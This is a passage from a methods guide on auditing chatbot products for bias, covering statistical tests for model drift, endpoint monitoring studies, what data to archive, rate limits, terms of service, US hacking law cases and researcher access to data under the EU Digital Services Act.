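(average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

This is an estimate of the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of the distance between two distributions. If the product has not changed, two answers from different dates should be about as similar as two from the same date, so the result should be close to zero. Suppose answers from the same date match at 20% of positions and answers from different dates match at 14%. The result would be 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.12. To get a p-value, the auditor shuffles the answers between the dates many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original.

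Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers to each, so a comparison took 250 answers from each side. The test had a median power of 77.4% to detect that someone had compressed a model or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. It nearly always detected that one model had replaced another, except between closely related Llama models, where power was about 75%.

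In summer 2024, they then tested 31 *endpoints* (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) for four of Meta's open Llama models. The answers from 11 endpoints differed from those of the models Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, whose endpoints passed every test.

Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed product, so an auditor has to compare its new answers with its earlier ones. This comparison can detect only changes that happen after the earlier answers were collected. On a website that accepts 150 prompts every three hours, the limit Wang and colleagues set for their own tests, collecting 250 answers takes about five hours.

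Because the test compares answers position by position, a new greeting at the start of every answer could produce a positive result even if the advice stayed the same. The test may also miss a change that affects only salary advice if the sentinel prompts are about other subjects. A positive result is a reason to repeat the name comparison, but the gap may have changed even if the result is negative.

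### Monitoring commercial endpoints

Running such a test every hour is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) sent the letter "x" and requested one token in reply, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. Small changes in the model shift these probabilities even if the chosen token stays the same. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking hourly for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

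They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. None of the companies they contacted confirmed a change. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By a rough calculation, that result is still compatible with about 0.4 detectable changes per endpoint per year.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, returned token probabilities. They therefore developed a test that needs only the reply. They searched for very short prompts for which two different first tokens were almost equally likely at temperature zero. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that one of the two tokens stops appearing. They checked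 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, sending up to five such prompts three times each, and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had replaced one Mistral model with another.

An auditor of a chat website can't use either method as it stands, because the website doesn't show probabilities or let users set the temperature. A test that compares ordinary answers is the better option there.

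Frequent testing also creates false alarms, as any large set of comparisons does. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits them by adding up the evidence from successive checks and reporting a change only when the total passes a fixed threshold. Each check uses 800 short requests. In trials on the researchers' own server, the system detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and compression at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It also flagged an endpoint run by the company Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched hardware providers after a failure.

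The settings used to run the sentinel prompts also matter. In *A Calibrated Instrument*, Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model answered much like one trained only on correct advice until 90% of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. An auditor who tests only one setting could miss a change that affects users of the other.

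### Separating lasting gaps from passing ones

To learn whether a gap between groups persists, the auditor has to repeat the comparison in several *waves*, or rounds of data collection. These invented results show the estimated gap between Jake and Jamal in two products. Each wave's estimate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

| Product | March | June | September | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
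| A | 6 points | 5 points | 7 points | 6.0 points |
| B | 6 points | 0 points | 1 point | 2.3 points |

Both products look the same in March. A test of whether the gap is equal in all three waves gives p = 0.64 for product A, whose average gap has an interval of 4.3 to 7.7 points. The same test gives p = 0.01 for product B, so its gap in March was probably temporary.

A gap that was significant in one wave and not in the next has not necessarily closed. If both waves have the same standard error, and a 4-point gap is significant in the first but a 2-point gap is not in the second, the difference between the two gaps is well within chance. Unusually large first estimates also tend to shrink in the next wave.

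*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) directly tested whether the results of an earlier audit had changed. Only one of that audit's four models, a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. The study retested nine effects on it, concerning the sex, origin and education of business founders, with prompts identical to the originals. It then checked for differences from the earlier results, first for all nine effects together and then for each one. A further sample showed how much the snapshot's results changed within five weeks, which gives a scale for judging the longer-term changes.

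Even a dated snapshot may change. Żatuchin treats version and time as a separate source of variance, because a company can change the compression, routing or safety filters without renaming the snapshot. An auditor can check for this by comparing answers from separate periods. Including an open model that the auditor runs on their own computer also helps, because if its results change between periods, something in the auditor's procedure has changed.

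An audit that treats the version as a factor should test the old and new versions while both are available, because otherwise the date and the version change together. Young and Matthews note that early models showed racial gaps in pain treatment and that recent ones have not shown measurable gaps in simple pain assessment. They suggest that training models to follow instructions and behave safely removed the most direct form of the bias. But the older results come from different studies with different tasks, so the comparison can't confirm their explanation.

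Newer versions do not always improve on older ones. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) measured stereotypes in the characters that five generations of OpenAI models invented. On most measures, bias fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and again to GPT-4o, then often rose in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. An auditor who had compared only the first three generations could have predicted that bias would keep falling.

### What to save

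The raw answers are the most important record, because nobody can recreate them after the model is gone. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* recommends publishing them with dates and presenting the results as a description of that time. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that journals and conferences also require prompt templates, model settings and the date of access. For an audit of a chat product, the archive should contain:

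- the exact text of every prompt, with its scenario, its cue and its place in the random order
- every complete answer, including refusals, failed requests and answers left out of the analysis
- the time of each request, and the model name and any server code that came back with the answer
- the access surface, subscription, location, memory state and settings
- the grader's version, instructions and individual scores
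- the analysis code and the dated plan
- all the answers to sentinel prompts and identical repeats

For a website, the auditor should also save the page as the user saw it, since plain text loses features such as links and warnings.

Żatuchin's correction shows why the original files matter. He could replace the results based on synthetic data because the real answers still existed. He also found that one test for drift had used a field that counted the word "Research" in each answer, an error that would be very hard to discover from a published summary.

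Saved answers don't prove that they came from the product. An auditor can make fabrication harder by depositing the files with an independent archive on the day of collection, or by asking another team to run a small sample at the same time.

### Findings about withdrawn versions

A company can fairly object if someone presents an old result as if it described the current product. GPT-4 no longer represents what most people use, so the bicycle offers it recommended in 2024 are not evidence that today's chatbots recommend offering Jamal less. The only way to find out whether they do is to repeat a small part of the audit.

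The old finding can still matter to the people the product affected. Someone who asked for a lower salary on a chatbot's advice may earn less for years after the company withdraws the model, and a regulator or court examining that period needs evidence about the version in use then. Old findings also help auditors decide what to test next. Giving GPT-4 a market price removed the racial gap in its bicycle offers, which is a good reason to vary the amount of information in a new audit, even if the gap has gone.

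The auditor should report the result in the past tense and state the product, access surface and dates. If neither the model nor its answers are still available, readers have only the auditor's account of what the product did.

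## Terms of service, quotas and legal rights of access

An outside auditor can repeat a test on a chat product only while the company allows access. Companies limit how many prompts a user can send, ban automated use of their websites, and can close the account of anyone who breaks their rules. These restrictions determine which experiments the auditor can run.

### What a quota does to a design

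Wang and colleagues limited their collection through the website to 150 prompts every three hours, or 1,200 a day if the program runs continuously. The table shows how long audits of different sizes would take at that rate and with prompts typed by hand at two minutes each.

| Audit | Prompts | At 150 every three hours | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 10-point gap between two groups | 780 | 16 hours | 26 hours |
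| Detect a 2-point gap between two groups | 19,600 | 16 days | 650 hours |
| Salary experiment by Geiger and colleagues, one model version | 98,800 | 82 days | 3,300 hours |
| The same experiment, four model versions | 395,200 | 329 days | 13,200 hours |

The first two rows assume independent answers, so they are minimums. Two minutes per prompt may also be optimistic. Seven people took 26 days to collect 1,140 mental health answers for Nguyen and colleagues. At that pace, 98,800 answers would take more than six years.

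A product may well change during an 82-day audit. The auditor can shorten the salary experiment to just over six days by sending each of its 7,600 prompts once instead of 13 times, but the standard errors then grow by a factor of up to √13, or about 3.6.

If the quota applies to each account separately, an auditor with five accounts could finish the full experiment in about 16 days. At $20 a month each, the accounts would cost $100, while Geiger and colleagues paid about $27 for the same number of API queries in 2024. Permission is a bigger obstacle than price, because a company may regard extra accounts as a way around its limits.

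The company may also detect the program and suspend the account. If the names are interleaved in small blocks, which also guards against updates, the answers collected before a suspension will still be balanced. If the company closes the account after 40% of the blocks, the intervals will be about 1.6 times as wide as planned. The log should show which prompt came just before a suspension, in case one group's cue triggered it.

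### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January, prohibit ChatGPT users from extracting output "automatically or programmatically" and from circumventing rate limits. Users must also register with accurate and complete information. Residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms. Different terms govern the API, where automated prompting is the normal use. A 2025 copy of the API customer agreement still prohibits circumventing rate limits and extracting data in ways the service does not permit.

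Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in the version for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, bans access "through a bot, script, or otherwise" unless the user has an API key or Anthropic's explicit permission. It also requires correct account details and forbids using the service to deceive anyone. A copy of the terms on Anthropic's site in July 2026 contained the same ban on bots. The European version applies to consumers acting mainly outside their profession, so it may not cover a researcher who audits Claude as part of a job.

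The May 2024 version of Google's general terms prohibited fake accounts, adversarial prompting outside Google's testing programmes, and automated access that ignores a web page's machine-readable instructions.

The companies' rules on publishing are less clear. OpenAI gives users ownership of the output but requires them to follow a separate publication policy. In an earlier version of that policy, OpenAI welcomed research on bias in its models and did not require advance notice. Anthropic's European terms forbid conduct that the company reasonably considers likely to expose it to "reputational harms". The terms do not mention audits, and the clause does not explicitly prohibit criticism, but Anthropic could try to apply it to an audit that finds discrimination.

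OpenAI also forbids using output about a person to make important decisions about them, such as whether to hire them or rent them a home. It could therefore object that an audit of ChatGPT as a hiring tool tests a prohibited use. The auditor would need evidence that employers use ChatGPT for hiring despite the ban, or could instead test the advice it gives job seekers.

OpenAI reserves the right to enforce rules it has not enforced before, so past tolerance gives an auditor little protection. OpenAI and Anthropic may also train their models on conversations unless the user opts out. An auditor should opt out before starting, because test prompts that enter the training data could change how a later model answers them. Even after a user opts out, Anthropic may train on material flagged for safety review.

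### Research programmes and the proposed safe harbour

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave selected outside researchers free API credits. OpenAI offered up to $1,000, which would buy about 3.7 million short queries at the price Geiger and colleagues paid. Anthropic's programme focused on safety and alignment. Google offered academics credits for its Gemini API. These programmes reduce the cost of API queries, the cheapest part of an audit, but do not give researchers permission to automate use of the chat website.

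Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these programmes could not replace independent access, because companies choose the participants and often do not tell applicants they were rejected. They reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Their evidence came from informal discussions among colleagues, and they withheld most details to protect researchers' identities. This evidence shows that suspensions happened but not how often. They also noted that their sample excludes anyone too worried to begin.

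"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would agree not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their access as authorised and waive any terms that forbid the research. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts and would restore any that it suspended wrongly. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal afterwards.

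The main difficulty is telling researchers from abusers, since someone caught misusing a model could claim to be testing it. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal protection would depend on what a person did, and people who broke the law or the disclosure rules would not qualify. This works better for lawsuits, where a court can examine the evidence later, than for automatic filters, which have to act immediately. A company's promise also cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

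For an audit of unequal treatment, the proposal has two further problems:

- **Approved accounts can be recognised.** Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies trace approved researchers' use through their API keys. A company could then treat that traffic differently from the public's, so the auditor would still need some answers from ordinary accounts.
- **A waiting period delays publication.** Disclosure rules often ask researchers to keep a flaw confidential for about 90 days. That makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but a gap in salary advice creates no such danger, and the product may change before the public learns about it.

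OpenAI responded to an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper by extending its safe harbour for security research to cover "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues still considered the scope ambiguous. It is unclear, for example, whether a comparison of salary advice for men and women would qualify. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues also found no appeals process at Anthropic, but its 2025 European terms refer users to one.

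US copyright law was another concern because it allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. Researchers petitioned for an exemption to study bias in AI systems, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, concluding that the obstacles they described did not come mainly from that law.

### What Sandvig v. Barr settled

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. If breaking a website's terms counted as either, an auditor who registered under a false name could be committing a crime. Christian Sandvig worried about this law when he proposed auditing platforms in 2014, and in 2016 he and other researchers sued the government.

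In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided in March 2020, a federal court in Washington, D.C. considered a plan by two computer scientists, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites and test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. The court held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not, by itself, a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It reasoned that the opposite reading would let every website owner define crimes through its terms. Because the planned research would not violate the Act under the court's reading, the court dismissed the case as moot and did not decide whether the Constitution protects such audits.

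The ruling comes from a trial court and does not bind other courts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly, but left open whether the Act covers limits on access that are written only in a contract. An auditor who bypasses a technical barrier, such as a block on their account, has a weaker defence than one who only breaks a written rule.

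*Sandvig v. Barr* also did not decide whether a company can sue an auditor for breach of contract. A dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ Labs, a company that collected data from public profiles, shows that an auditor with a good defence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may still lose a contract claim. An appeals court found in 2022 that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the Act applied to public pages. Later that year, a trial court in California ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and by using contractors who created false identities. A court might view an academic audit more favourably than hiQ's commercial scraping, but a research purpose does not release an auditor from a contract.

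California law also governs OpenAI's American terms. The terms require arbitration for most disputes but let the company ask a court to stop unauthorised use. An organisation that agrees to them, such as a university, must cover OpenAI's losses from certain claims by other people. OpenAI might struggle to show that a few thousand salary questions caused it any loss, but it can end the audit just as effectively by closing the account, which is easier than suing.

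### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers certain rights to data from very large platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT's declared average monthly users in the EU had reached the designation threshold of 45 million. The designation brings additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights. These duties had not yet begun in early December 2026, as OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

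The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission as calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service", because it responds to prompts and can search the web while doing so. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that OpenAI did not contest this description.

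Tobias Mast, a media law researcher, considers the classification defensible because many people use chatbots to search and the definition does not prescribe a format. But he points out in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (Mast, 2026) that lawmakers designed the Act for services that distribute other people's content, while a chatbot also creates its own. The Commission had not published the decision itself when he commented on 2 September.

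### Search or conversation

An audit of salary or health advice often concerns answers that the model writes without searching, and lawyers disagree about whether the designation covers such answers. In October 2025, the legal scholar Joan Barata argued in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. OpenAI's published EU user numbers likewise count only the use of ChatGPT for search, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

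*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the designation may leave conversations largely uncovered. For example, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

A company designated under the DSA must assess risks from its service and "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could be one of these systems. Even if that argument fails, they expect the assessment to examine how the underlying model selects and presents information. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right.

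The wider reading is more practical for auditors. ChatGPT can search the web automatically, so it might search for one repeat of a salary question and not for the next. Under the narrow reading, an answer's legal status would then depend on whether ChatGPT searched, which the user did not choose and which could depend on the name in the prompt. The auditor should record whether each answer used search, but should compare the names across all answers before analysing the searched ones separately.

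### Two routes to data

Article 40 of the Act creates two routes for researchers who study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Vetted access, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit bodies | Researchers at a research organisation who pass a regulator's vetting |
| What they can get | Data publicly accessible on the service's interface | Internal data needed for an approved project |
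| Who gives access | The company | The company, at the request of the regulator in its EU home country |

On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. Vetted researchers must also publish their results free of charge. The procedure for vetted access took effect on 29 October 2025 through a *delegated act*, a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts under an existing law. Researchers apply through a common portal. If the company does not have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, the company can ask the regulator to change the request.

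Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch already uses vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take visitors away from news sites. They expect ChatGPT's designation to permit the same kind of investigation.

Neither route expressly gives researchers the right to run experiments. The public-data route fits social media well because posts exist before a researcher asks for them, whereas a chatbot generates its answer only after receiving a prompt. An auditor could argue that any answer the website gives to any visitor is publicly accessible, while OpenAI could reply that the law covers existing data and does not oblige it to generate more. The Commission's fine against the social network X in December 2025 supports a broad right to collect public data, since the Commission objected, among other things, to X's terms banning eligible researchers from scraping.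 The decision does not settle whether researchers may send a chatbot thousands of prompts.

Vetted access is more promising for experiments that the company has already run. The delegated act lists the results of A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows users different versions of a feature, as an example of data that researchers can request. Researchers could also ask for tests like OpenAI's study of names. But if the company has never tested health advice by race, it can answer that it has no such data. Without legal advice, an auditor in Europe should therefore not treat either route as permission to ignore the ban on automated use.

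### What prompts alone cannot reveal

An experiment with prompts can show that a name changes the answer, but several questions remain that require information from the company.

| Question | What the company could provide |
|---|---|
| Which layer of the product caused the gap? | A record of the routing, filters and hidden instructions for each answer |
| Did the product change during the audit? | A version identifier with every answer |
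| How many users does the gap affect? | Logs showing how often people send each cue with each kind of request |
| Does the gap extend to requests nobody tested? | A random sample of real requests, with personal details removed |
| Why does the model behave this way? | Its training data, internal tests and weights |

For example, suppose a chatbot uses a large model that recommends a doctor in 70% of answers and a small one that does so in 30%. The name has no effect within either model, but the router sends 20% of Jake's prompts and 50% of Jamal's to the small one. Jake then gets the recommendation in 62% of answers and Jamal in 50%. From the answers alone, the auditor would find a 12-point gap but could not tell that the router caused it. (These figures are invented.)

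A version identifier would point to the router, but it would not prove that each model treats the names equally, because the name helped decide which prompts each model received. To check that, the auditor would have to send the same prompts with both names directly to each model.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors cannot explain a system's failures, or reliably find rare ones, from prompts and answers alone. They recommend access to the model's weights and internal activity, and to information about how the company built it. Longpre and colleagues add that researchers need continued access to a fixed model, which would also prevent version drift.

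Deeper access could expose a company's trade secrets or let someone copy its model. Casper and colleagues suggest reducing the risk with secure interfaces, inspections on the company's premises and legal agreements. Access to the model's weights would still not be enough to audit a chat product, because they do not include the router, the filters or the memory feature. Logs and version identifiers would help auditors explain and generalise their results without exposing the weights.

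### Inventing users

Audits have always involved deception, since a landlord or employer who knows about a test may behave differently. Kline and colleagues sent more than 83,000 false applications to employers, whose staff may have spent time reading them. No staff member has to read the messages sent to a chatbot, so most audits of chat products burden other people much less. Rules that protect human research subjects generally do not apply when only software responds.

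Test messages can still harm people. Anthropic's terms provide for safety reviews of flagged material, so an invented suicide threat could take a reviewer's attention from a real one. An auditor who tests such messages should send as few as the design allows, and may have good reason to warn the company. But a warning could lead the company to treat the test differently, so an independent ethics board should consider whether the possible benefit justifies secrecy.

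Audits with invented users may also use real people's information. Several audits placed real conversations before a question to signal the user's group. Those conversations can include health problems or family disputes, and the people who wrote them may not have expected a researcher to send their messages to another company. Removing names is not always enough, because a job, a town and an illness can together identify someone. Auditors can instead write new conversations on the same topics, though these may be less realistic.

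The terms also affect where an auditor can place the cue. OpenAI and Anthropic require accurate details when a person creates an account, but these registration rules do not require every statement in a prompt to be true. An auditor can therefore register under their own name and put "My name is Jamal" in the message or the memory. Testing whether the product reacts to the name on the account itself would require false registration. Recruiting real volunteers with different names would avoid this, but the names would no longer be randomly assigned.
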